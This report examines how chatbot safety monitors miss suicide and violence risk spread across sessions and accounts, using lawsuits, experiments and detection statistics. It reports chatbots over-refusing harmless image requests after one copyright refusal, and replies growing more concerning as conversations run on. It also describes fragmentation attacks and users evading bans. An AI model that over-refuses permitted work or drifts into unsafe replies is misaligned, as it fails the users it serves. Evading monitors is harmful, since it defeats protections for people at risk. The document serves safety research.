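# Detecting risk that is spread across many chatbot sessions and accounts

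## What does it mean for risk to be spread across sessions and accounts?

Many people talk to AI chatbots about their troubles, and a small share of them are in danger of suicide or self-harm, or of hurting someone else. Chatbot companies run automated checks for these dangers, but most of the checks judge one message or one conversation at a time. They can miss a person whose warning signs are scattered over several conversations, accounts or companies' products, because no single piece is alarming enough to draw a response. The subject reached the public through cases such as the suicide of the American teenager Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. After the shooting, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, OpenAI's chief executive apologised that the company had not alerted police to an account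 it had already banned.

A session is one conversation with a chatbot, from the first message until the user leaves or opens a new one. Fragmentation means that one person's activity is spread across sessions, accounts or companies, whether or not the person intends it. The obvious remedy is aggregation-based monitoring, which combines signals from several sessions, accounts or companies before judging risk. This monitoring depends on linkage, which means deciding that two sessions, accounts or records belong to the same person.

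### How a per-conversation safeguard works

A per-conversation safeguard is a check that uses only the current message or conversation to decide how to respond. It usually relies on a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, described its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for passages that suggest suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including fictional ones. A classifier typically gives the text a score, such as a number between 0 and 1. A score above a threshold chosen by the company produces a flag, a mark on the message or session.

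Companies differ in what they do with a flag. On Claude's website, a flag brings up a banner with helplines and other crisis resources. An Anthropic help page explains that the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude, which still writes its own reply and has been trained separately for that. Other flags go to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users nominate a friend or relative in advance. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message with no transcript.

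Reviewers can consider more than the classifier did. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), they weigh the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. But they examine what automated systems have already flagged. If a flag depends on a single conversation, reviewers never see a person whose conversations all score low, even if those conversations would be worrying when read together.

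Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, put this gap into mathematical form. They take a session S made up of turns t₁ to tₙ, each turn being a user's message and the model's reply, and write g(tᵢ) for the risk score that a check gives to turn i by itself. The gap exists when three things hold together:

- the session as a whole violates the policy that the check enforces;
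- every turn looks low-risk alone, so the largest g(tᵢ) is below the threshold τ;
- a second score, G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁), which also takes in the earlier turns, does reach its own threshold θ somewhere in the session.

Risk is spread across three messages if, for example, they score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 against a threshold of 0.7 but together give real grounds for worry. The same definition applies to whole sessions or accounts. Because the pieces must be worrying when combined, the definition excludes a person who shows no sign of risk in any of them, and combining the pieces won't detect that person.

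### The terms for success and failure

Recall is the share of risky cases that a system catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually raises both, because the system then flags more people who are in danger and more people who are fine.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly risky, which matters to a reviewer with a full queue. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the risk is among everyone being monitored. When a risk is rare, harmless users outnumber the others so heavily that even a small false positive rate can fill the queue with false alarms. Suicidal crises are rare in this way. In October 2025, OpenAI classed mental health emergencies as low-prevalence events.

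The meaning of "truly risky" is less clear than it looks. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A monitor that flagged such people would have very low precision if only deaths counted as true cases, but it might have fairly high precision if a true case was anyone who needed help on the day they were flagged. Evaluators who report precision therefore need to say what they counted as a true case.

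Recall can also be poor for reasons unrelated to fragmentation. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parental alerts did not arrive. Because the signs were already explicit, better linking of sessions and accounts would have added little.

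### Four levels of fragmentation

The pieces can lie at four distances from one another, and each step outward asks more of a monitor.

| Where the signs lie | What a monitor must hold | What it must link |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in one session | The conversation so far | Nothing, since the messages already form one thread |
| Sessions in one account | Text, notes or counts from closed sessions | Sessions, through the account they share |
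| Accounts at one company | The same for each account, with details such as email address, phone number or device | Accounts that seem to belong to one person |
| Products of different companies | A record or warning that can pass between companies | People, through an identifier that both companies have |

Saltz and Leibowicz use a similar ladder, which starts from the single message and ends with signals from outside the chatbot altogether.

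Teresa, an invented user, has just lost her job as a bookkeeper and opens a chat to redraft her CV. An hour in, she mentions that she has hardly slept for weeks. Later she writes that her brother, who is lending her money, would be better off without her, and then she asks for help with a letter to him. A clinician would pay attention to the remark about her brother, because Saltz and Leibowicz list a sense of being a burden among the implicit markers of suicidal thinking. A system that checks each message separately might flag none of them.

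Chatbots have often missed risk that builds up within a single conversation, even when they had the whole conversation to check. Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, tested four leading chatbots in 2025 and found that they missed warning signs that emerged gradually. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in 86% of longer scenarios. The two tests apply different standards, so the difference may not be due to length alone, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5.

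Now suppose that Teresa opens a new chat for each subject. She discusses the CV on Monday, her sleep on Wednesday, and the letter ten days later. The last chat looks like family correspondence. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this situation and warns that a later conversation may appear benign without the earlier one. To address this, the company introduced a system in May 2026 that carries short notes about serious safety concerns from one chat to the next for a limited time.

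Before that, little seems to have carried over between sessions, at least for copyright violations. In the experiment reported in *The Violation State* (2026), 30 separate ChatGPT sessions triggered copyright refusals, and each new session began with the same safety behaviour as the first. This result may not apply to suicide risk, which is very different from copyright, and the paper acknowledges that account-level systems might work on a longer timescale than the experiment covered.

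A company can also count how many of an account's chats are serious enough to act on individually. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and perhaps to pause the account after several such endings. Counting requires very little stored text, but it would miss someone like Teresa, whose chats are all too mild to count. Linking chats by account isn't always reliable either, because if Teresa's brother shares her login, the combined history describes two people.

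Teresa also uses an older account, under her former work address, for questions about debt. One company now holds all the relevant conversations, but it must infer that they came from the same person. Two accounts used on one laptop may belong to one woman or to a married couple. Linking them wrongly would add one person's despair to another's record, and missing a real link would leave that user's record incomplete. OpenAI already does some of this linking for enforcement. It says that after a serious violation it may ban the same user's other accounts and take steps to detect new ones. It does not explain how it recognises these accounts, and it mentions the practice only in connection with bans.

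On her worst nights, Teresa talks to a companion app made by another firm because it feels more like a friend. Each company has only some of her conversations, and improving its own classifier would not give it the rest.

It is uncertain how many people use chatbots from more than one company. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that 28.8% of 354 people who used chatbots for emotional support named more than one platform. The app-data firm Apptopia (2026) found less overlap among American users, of whom 86% used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. The two populations differ, and Apptopia left out people who had only tried an app once or twice. Surveys that ask looser questions find more overlap. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age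 groups* (2026), the shares of US adults who ever use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%, so some people must use several. None of these figures measures how often one person's warning signs are split between platforms. They suggest that most users stay with one company, and that the minority who use several may be larger among people seeking emotional support.

Looking for risk across sessions and accounts requires someone to keep more data than checking each conversation separately. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that detecting a pattern over time can require sensitive history, and that a safety mechanism that gathers unrelated information can create a new risk.

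### Why one person's activity ends up in pieces

Much of this spreading is probably habit. Chatbot apps offer a new chat at every visit, and a person who asks about a CV and then about sleep has no reason to keep both in one thread. Someone may use one chatbot at work because the employer pays for it and another at home. People who spread their conversations out of habit often use the same account or phone, so a monitor with the right access could link many of those conversations with little doubt.

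Concealment is harder to deal with. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people in crisis avoid disclosing it because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. Stigma keeps others quiet. Such people may keep the worst subjects in a second account or hide why they are asking. The writer Django Ellenhorn, whose autobiographical essay the primer cites, disguised the purpose of his questions to a chatbot while he was actively suicidal. People who hide on purpose remove the links a company needs to connect their sessions and accounts, and they may hide more carefully if they learn that it has begun connecting them.

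Risk also spreads when people come back after a refusal or a ban. A refused user opens a new chat, and a banned user opens a new account or goes to a competitor. Researchers on crime and drug policy use the word "displacement" when a risky activity moves somewhere that monitoring does not cover. Here the safeguard causes some of the spread, but the company has a record of the earlier refusal or ban to compare with later activity.

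One person's risk can be spread in all of these ways. Teresa began by opening a new chat for each topic. If she saw a helpline banner, she might wonder who was reading her chats and switch to the older account.

### Vulnerable users and deliberate attackers

Security researchers mostly study fragmentation as a deliberate tactic. Mishra and colleagues use the term "fragmentation attack" for cases where a user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and then combines the answers. Some attackers also use multiple accounts and models from different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a banned cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had sought help with phishing, and a growing number of malicious groups that appeared to use several companies' models.

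An attacker's pieces fit together into a finished answer, which is where the danger lies. Teresa's pieces need not fit together, because the danger is in her own state, which shows more in what she writes than in the replies she gets. People can move toward crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within a single conversation, so a warning sign from last month may no longer hold, whereas an attacker still has the answers collected then.

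An attacker and a person in crisis may look the same to an automated monitor, which may see only a run of low-scoring sessions over two or three accounts, one of them opened after a ban. They need very different responses. A ban obstructs an attacker, but Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off the conversation may itself harm someone in crisis. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Choosing the right response requires someone to judge intent, which the company concedes its automated systems may not fully capture. Test results from the attack literature are therefore good evidence on whether weak signals can be combined, but weaker evidence on how well combining them would find people in distress.

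### Two older versions of the problem

A prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) is a government database of the controlled medicines dispensed to each patient, which doctors and pharmacists can consult. It is comparable to detecting risk across chatbot sessions and accounts because each doctor may see one reasonable request, and only the combined records show a multiple prescriber episode. In such an episode, often called doctor shopping, a patient gets monitored medicines from more than a set number of prescribers within a set period. The two cases are also alike because the person involved may well need care.

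Risk spread across chatbot sessions and accounts is comparable to structuring, in which people split cash transactions to avoid a report that a larger sum would trigger. A threshold on each transaction misses the total, so banks have to add up deposits across days, branches and accounts. Unlike people who structure transactions, many chatbot users do not spread risk on purpose.

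## How have safeguards missed people whose warning signs were scattered?

Lawsuits have made two cases unusually well documented. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. The 18-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooter used two ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI banned the first eight months before the attack. Only the shooter's warning signs were split between accounts. The Raine case is a useful comparison because OpenAI allegedly had all the signs in one place and still did not act on them.

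### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

Adam's parents allege in the *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for them in a San Francisco court, that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image in his conversations and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The parents also allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although it could have done so and could have sent messages to human reviewers. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, not court findings.

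If the figures are right, 23 messages in Adam's account scored above 90%, and any one of them would have justified reviewing the rest of the account. OpenAI therefore did not need to combine weak signals to see that he was in danger, and better linkage would not have helped. The alleged failure came after detection, when OpenAI did not act in proportion to the number or seriousness of the flags.

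The weekly count shows the direction of change, which no single score can, but it is hard to interpret. The parents also allege that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so the flags may have risen roughly in step with his other messages. A monitor that tracked the number of flags would have shown a steep increase, whereas one that tracked the proportion of messages flagged might have shown very little. The number is probably the better guide for a person in distress, because someone whose messages draw 20 self-harm flags a week is no safer if they also send hundreds of messages about homework.

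The scores could also be badly wrong. According to Adam's parents, the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm, despite its subject and the months of flagged messages before it. If the system had carried the earlier flags forward, they would have been good reason to treat the image as serious whatever its score.

In its November 2025 answer to the parents' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, argued that he had misused the product, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is accurate, ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger, each time within the conversation. In a blog post published on 26 August 2025, the day the parents first sued, and quoted in the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. ChatGPT might point to a helpline at first and give an unsafe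 answer many messages later. That may help to explain poor replies, but it does not explain why hundreds of flags led to no further action.

A shortage of reviewers may partly explain such failures in general. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. Combining signals across sessions could help such a team decide which accounts to read first, but it could also increase the number of accounts waiting for review.

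KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in December 2026, families suing OpenAI over deaths were still contesting the company's legal responsibility in San Francisco. One parent, Charbel Habib, lost his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. He believes the conversations led Mathias to think that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

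Neither word would normally set off a self-harm classifier, and in a single session they might suggest only an interest in philosophy. If the repetition was a warning sign, only a comparison of sessions could reveal it. But Habib recognised it after his son's death, when he knew what to look for, whereas a monitor would have to recognise it beforehand and distinguish his son from the many other teenagers who like Greek philosophy.

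### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people at her home and the local secondary school, then killed herself. She was also a vulnerable user. In a ruling quoted in CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge wrote that she had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

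O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack. In June 2025, an automated system detected the first account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold at the time.

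The plaintiffs give a different account of that decision. According to Courthouse News, they claim that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and suggested contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders refused. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 further complaints, filed in September 2026, which allege that the public relations team overruled the safety staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the executive named in those complaints had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role.

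Whichever version is true, people at OpenAI had reviewed the account before the company decided against a referral. The first failure was therefore in judgement or the rules that guided it, not a result of scattered warning signs. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria and would report the same account to the police under the new ones.

The second failure came when the shooter opened another account and went on using ChatGPT. According to O'Leary, OpenAI already had a system for recognising people who return after a ban, including for violent activities, but it did not link her new account to the banned one. The company discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

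It is still not clear why the system failed. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) called the reason for the late discovery unclear, and OpenAI's letter does not give one. Futurism reports that the second account used the shooter's real name. This fits the order of events, since staff could have searched for the name once they learned it.

Matching names might have revealed the link earlier if the first account had also used that name. Names are poor identifiers across hundreds of millions of users, because many people share one and anyone can make one up. They are more useful when a company is searching for a short list of people it has already banned for violent content. O'Leary's promise to concentrate on the "highest risk offenders" is consistent with this narrower search.

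The ban also helped to create the problem by splitting the shooter's record. Until June 2025 her known history was in one place. Her later conversations began on a new account, and anyone who reviewed it would have had to judge it without the earlier record. According to Mother Jones, one of the lawsuits alleges that the ban was really a one-off deactivation, and that OpenAI's published guidance made it easy to get round. If so, the company was helping banned users to return while relying on another system to identify them when they did.

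OpenAI might have found her without linking her second account to her first. According to Courthouse News, the plaintiffs claim that she continued to plan gun violence on the second account. If so, a check of that account's content alone should have had a fair chance of flagging it. O'Leary did not say whether any automated system flagged the account. She promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its systems use for violent activity, which would help if the conversations had scored just below them.

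Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post based on reporting by TechCrunch, describes a motion in which OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police. The company also defends ChatGPT's behaviour by pointing out that it refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

These numbers may help OpenAI defend the individual replies, but they also suggest that it could have used the number of refusals as a warning sign. A running count is easy to keep, and 1,800 refusals is a lot, even across two accounts. To know whether such a count would be useful, OpenAI would have to compare it with the counts for harmless users, since a crime novelist or a bored teenager might also get many refusals.

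CP24 reports that the judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT logs on 8 December 2026, apart from conversations about weapons and explosives. If the logs show which account each conversation came from, outsiders may soon be able to judge whether the second account was alarming by itself or only in light of the first.

Even if OpenAI had been better at linking accounts, it might not have prevented the attack. Its staff had already decided not to call the police about the first account, and if they had found the second in time, they might just have banned that one too. But they would have learned from the link that someone they had banned for violent content had come back and carried on. Threat assessment experts told Mother Jones that perpetrators often get past technology companies' restrictions and continue to refine their plans. Returning after a ban is therefore a plausible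 warning sign, though probably a weak one alone, because many banned users presumably return just to get their chatbot back.

### Testing across sessions

Lawsuits describe extreme cases, and experiments can show whether the same weaknesses appear under ordinary conditions. *The Violation State*, the copyright study mentioned earlier, gives some direct evidence on whether ChatGPT's safeguards carried anything from one session to the next. Its author, Bentley DeVilling, ran every session by hand on 14 November 2025, using GPT-5.1.

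In 30 of the sessions, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph of a room and asked ChatGPT to remove the watermark. ChatGPT refused, and then refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests in those sessions, including one for a coffee cup on a table. In ten comparison sessions without the watermark request, it refused none of 40 harmless image requests. The earlier violation arguably affected the rest of the session much too strongly, but opening a new chat cleared the block, with no visible effect carrying over.

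A copyright test is weak evidence about suicide risk. It also cannot rule out that OpenAI recorded every violation without changing anything DeVilling could see.

DeVilling noticed the lack of escalation while running the sessions, but the experiment was not designed to measure it. The paper also has small inconsistencies. For example, it reports 116 refusals, but its breakdown by time adds up to 117. The study was published in January 2026 and predates OpenAI's safety summaries, the notes described earlier that pass between chats.

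### Risk that builds up within a conversation

Researchers have done more work on single conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, an audit in which one AI model plays a vulnerable user, another is the chatbot under test, and a third scores the chatbot's replies.

The researchers paired five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran three conversations between each of the 30 resulting profiles and each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The 810 conversations had a median length of eight turns and a maximum of ten. The scoring model rated each reply for "concerning behaviour" on a scale from 1 to 10.

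Across the whole set, scores rose as conversations went on, and they rose faster for simulated users with mania or psychosis than for those with depression. Some conversations hardly got worse, and some got worse and then recovered. Of the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best by a wide margin, with an average score of 1.02, close to the minimum. GPT-5 was next at 3.02. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's. Companies have since replaced many of the models tested.

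The researchers then took the first reply scoring 7 or more in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. The replies that followed were also less concerning for at least five more turns. An early warning can therefore be more useful than a late one, at least within a conversation.

Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that filters that check one response at a time largely miss this kind of harm. Their results support that view, with two reservations. They instructed the simulated users to try to draw out a failure, so some of the rise may reflect increasing pressure from those users. And each conversation ended once the simulated user judged that it had succeeded, which tends to put the worst reply last.

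SIM-VAIL also tracks how poor behaviour by the chatbot builds up, which is different from tracking a person's warning signs, although each can worsen the other. A company could in principle improve every reply in the audit and still fail to notice that one user had mentioned hopelessness in four separate chats.

The audit also shows that small pieces of a conversation are hard to judge. When 27 clinicians rated individual exchanges, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.41 with one another, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.49 with the scoring model. Agreement was higher between the model and a psychiatrist who rated whole conversations, at 0.73 on a related measure. The psychiatrist was the study's lead author and the two measures are not directly comparable, but the difference fits the idea that risk is easier to judge with more context.

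Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, a method for scoring how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. One of its five criteria is whether the chatbot detects the risk. Clinicians wrote ten profiles of simulated users, who varied in their level of risk and in how openly they disclosed it, from stating their thoughts directly to only hinting at them.

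The team produced 90 conversations between simulated users and three chatbots, and three clinicians rated each one. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An AI judge using the same criteria agreed with their consensus at 0.81, which suggests that a model can apply clinical criteria about as consistently as clinicians do. However, this result is about the scoring method, and the clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were. Realism matters most for the users who only hint at their distress, because an AI model may write more obvious hints than a real person would.

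In both projects, each simulated person's story fits into one conversation. Bentley and colleagues capped each conversation at 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardise the time clinicians spent on rating. SIM-VAIL tested the chatbots through developer interfaces, without the memory features that a consumer product might have. So neither project can show what happens when the same hints are spread over several sessions or accounts.

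Researchers could adapt the method fairly easily by dividing one of the less open profiles among three chats and comparing the results with those from the undivided version. Writing the ordinary conversations in between would be harder. A real user's hints are scattered among chats about recipes, spreadsheets and homework, and a test without these would make the signs too easy to find.

### How often the signs are scattered

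The surveys described earlier count products, so they do not measure how many people keep a second account with the same company or talk about a bad month across dozens of chats. They also do not identify which users were in danger.

Scattered warning signs are probably less common in lawsuits than among people in danger generally, because cases are more likely to come to light when there is a long record in one place. Before the complaints of September 2026, NPR had found more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms, most of them involving ChatGPT. Adam Raine's parents learned what he had been writing by searching his devices after he died. If someone leaves a few mild conversations on each of three services, the family may never find them all, and a lawyer would have little to build a case on.

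A company could measure part of the problem from its own records. For accounts on which reviewers eventually confirmed a serious risk, it could count how many sessions contained warning signs and how many of those would have triggered a flag on their own. This would underestimate the problem, because reviewers are least likely to confirm a risk when the signs are faint and far apart. Second accounts would be harder to count, since a company can include only those it has linked.

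## How much does combining weak signals help, and how many false alarms does it bring?

Suppose a chatbot company has 1,000,000 users, who each have ten sessions in two weeks. One thousand of them, including Teresa, are at risk. The company's classifier flags 20% of the sessions of users at risk and 2% of everyone else's. Each flag is a weak signal, because the classifier misses four in five of the at-risk users' sessions, and nearly all the sessions it flags come from users who are not at risk.

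The flag rates are hypothetical, but the share of users at risk, 0.1%, is close to a published figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that these early estimates might change substantially. The suicide figure leaves out people like Teresa, who never say anything explicit.

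### How evidence adds up

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a flag should change the estimate of a person's risk. It is simplest in odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false. Before any sessions, the odds that a given user is at risk are 1,000 to 999,000, or 1 to 999. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

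The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence turns up among people at risk, divided by how often it turns up among everyone else. For a flag, it is 20% divided by 2%, or 10. A user whose first session draws a flag therefore has odds of 10 to 999 of being at risk, a probability of about 1%. A session without a flag is weak evidence that the user is not at risk, with a ratio of 80% divided by 98%, or about 0.82.

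The ratios from several sessions multiply together if the sessions are independent. Independence has a narrow meaning here. Among people at risk, a flag on one session must not make a flag on the next any likelier, and the same must hold among everyone else. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each session contributes a log likelihood ratio (LLR):

log odds after n sessions = log odds at the start + LLR₁ + LLR₂ + … + LLRₙ

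In base-10 log odds, every user starts at about −3. A flag adds 1, and a quiet session subtracts about 0.09. Three flags in three sessions bring the total to zero, or even odds. Three flags in ten sessions bring it to about −0.6, a probability of 19%, because the seven quiet sessions lower the total. One flag in ten sessions gives a probability of 0.16%, hardly more than the starting 0.1%.

### One flag, two flags or three

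The simplest way to combine sessions is to count flags and raise an alarm when the count reaches a set number. If each session independently has a 20% chance of being flagged for someone at risk and a 2% chance for anyone else, the chance of at least one flag in ten sessions is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, for someone at risk and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, for anyone else. The binomial distribution gives the chances for rules that require more flags.

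| Flags needed for an alarm | People at risk found, of 1,000 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 893 | about 183,000 | 0.5% |
| Two | 624 | about 16,000 | 3.7% |
| Three | 322 | about 860 | 27% |
| Four | 121 | about 30 | 80% |

Requiring three flags instead of one cuts false alarms by a factor of more than 200, while the number of people found falls by a little under two thirds. This difference is the statistical case for combining sessions. The loss of recall is still large, since the three-flag rule misses 678 people whom the company could have helped.

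The right rule depends on what an alarm sets off. Showing a helpline banner to 16,000 people who don't need it may do little harm, so two flags could be enough for that. Sending 16,000 mistaken messages to worried relatives would do more harm, so that step should require stronger evidence.

When everyone has ten sessions, ranking users by their number of flags gives the same order as ranking them by their log odds, so no other use of the same flags would find more people for the same number of false alarms. Using more sessions would. Over twenty sessions, a four-flag rule would find 589 people with about 600 false alarms, which is more people and fewer false alarms than the three-flag rule over ten sessions. But the company would have to keep the data for twice as long, and some people would be in danger well before their twentieth session.

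Precision also depends on the base rate. If 0.15% of users were at risk, the three-flag rule would have a precision of 36%. OpenAI compares its own problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. At that base rate, the rule's precision would be below 4%.

### A running total with an alarm

A company doesn't have to wait for a fixed number of sessions before deciding whether to raise an alarm. It can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero and adds the log likelihood ratio of each new observation. It ends with an alarm if the total reaches an upper limit, ends with an all-clear if the total reaches a lower limit, and otherwise continues.

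If the company is willing to raise false alarms for 0.1% of ordinary users and miss 10% of people at risk, Wald's formulas give limits of about 2.95 and −1. Three flags in a row would then raise an alarm, and twelve quiet sessions would clear a user. *SweepSketch* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, notes that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average under ideal conditions. In its setting, the signal appears in 90% of attack packets and about 3% of harmless ones, so two packets are enough. Chat histories take longer to judge because most sessions from someone in danger may look ordinary.

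An all-clear makes sense only if a person's state stays the same, and Teresa was well until she lost her job. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is designed to detect a change. It has no lower limit, and its total never falls below zero. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard form:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + LLRₙ), with an alarm when Sₙ reaches a threshold h

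Suppose Teresa has fifty quiet sessions over ten weeks while she is employed, and then five sessions of which the first, third and fifth draw flags. A plain sum would end at about −1.6 because the earlier quiet sessions offset the later flags. The CUSUM total is still zero when the trouble starts and reaches 2.8 by the fifth session, enough for an alarm if the threshold h is 2.5. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but raise more false alarms.

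The calculation can use risk scores instead of yes-or-no flags, which treat a score just under the threshold like a score of zero. *SafeDream* (2026), which is about deliberate attackers, subtracts the average score for harmless conversations from each turn's risk score and adds the result to the total. It also sets a grey zone below the alarm threshold, where the system examines the conversation more closely before deciding. A company could have a person review cases in such a zone before it contacts anyone.

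A monitor that runs continuously will eventually raise alarms about many ordinary people. If the company applied the three-flag rule afresh every fortnight, each ordinary user would have only a 0.09% chance of triggering an alarm in any one fortnight, but about 22,000 of them would trigger at least one within a year.

The method also relies on good estimates of the flag rates. If someone at risk is flagged in fewer than about 8% of sessions, the unflagged sessions subtract more than the flagged ones add, and the total keeps falling back towards zero. A person who only hints at distress might be flagged in 5% of sessions, more than twice the ordinary rate, and still look safer each week. As *Many Steps into One* (2026) points out, analyses of CUSUM with wrong settings have tended to assume that the total rises after the change. This may not be true for the people who are hardest to detect.

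### Missing links and mistaken ones

Suppose everyone at risk splits their sessions evenly between two accounts, as Teresa might with her old work address, and the company does not link the accounts. The three-flag rule then needs three flags among the five sessions on one account, and it finds about 112 people instead of 322. If the split is eight sessions and two, it finds about 203.

A one-flag rule would still find everyone it found before the split, because it doesn't depend on combining sessions. Missing links between accounts make the stricter rules, which keep false alarms down, find fewer people. If the company relaxed its rule to two flags per account, it would find 456 people but return to about 16,000 false alarms.

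Combining sessions from different people adds false alarms. If four ordinary users share an account, its forty sessions have a 4.6% chance of producing at least three flags, compared with 0.09% for one user's ten sessions. With 10,000 such accounts, covering only 4% of users, total false alarms would rise from about 860 to about 1,300, and precision would fall from 27% to 20%. A company would cause the same problem if it wrongly merged the accounts of people in one household.

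A log-odds score works better than a count because it falls with each session that raises no flag. Three flags in forty sessions give a score of about −0.3, which is weak evidence against risk. But this can also hide a person at risk who shares an account. If she has an account to herself, she will score about +1.3 on average after ten sessions. If she shares it with three family members who are well, the joint score will average about −0.7, because their requests for recipes and homework help count as evidence that she is safe.

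### Long histories can look like risky ones

Forty sessions trigger the three-flag rule just as often when they all come from one talkative person. A test that compares long risky histories with short harmless ones can therefore make a monitor look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, an older set of conversations, where counting user turns perfectly separated the gradually risky conversations, which all had three, from the others, which all had one.

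Their own benchmark pairs risky sessions with harmless ones on the same topic, and every session is eight turns long. The usual measure for such tests is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen risky session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Three signals tracked drift from the original topic, the build-up of sensitive details and the chatbot's declining refusals. A weighted average of them reached only about 0.60 on a paraphrased version of the benchmark. Off-the-shelf safety models scored close to 1.

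The benchmark sessions are synthetic, so Mishra and colleagues also tested the detectors on 972 sessions that drew on human-written messages. The AUROC of one safety model, Llama Guard 3, fell to 0.695, while that of another, Qwen3Guard, stayed at 0.997. The team's own detector, trained only on synthetic sessions, scored 0.919. The risky and harmless sessions were again equal in length, but they came from different collections, so a detector could have raised its score by recognising the source. Most of the risky sessions involve deliberate misuse. AUROC also does not account for the base rate, so a detector that scores 0.919 could still have very low precision among a million users.

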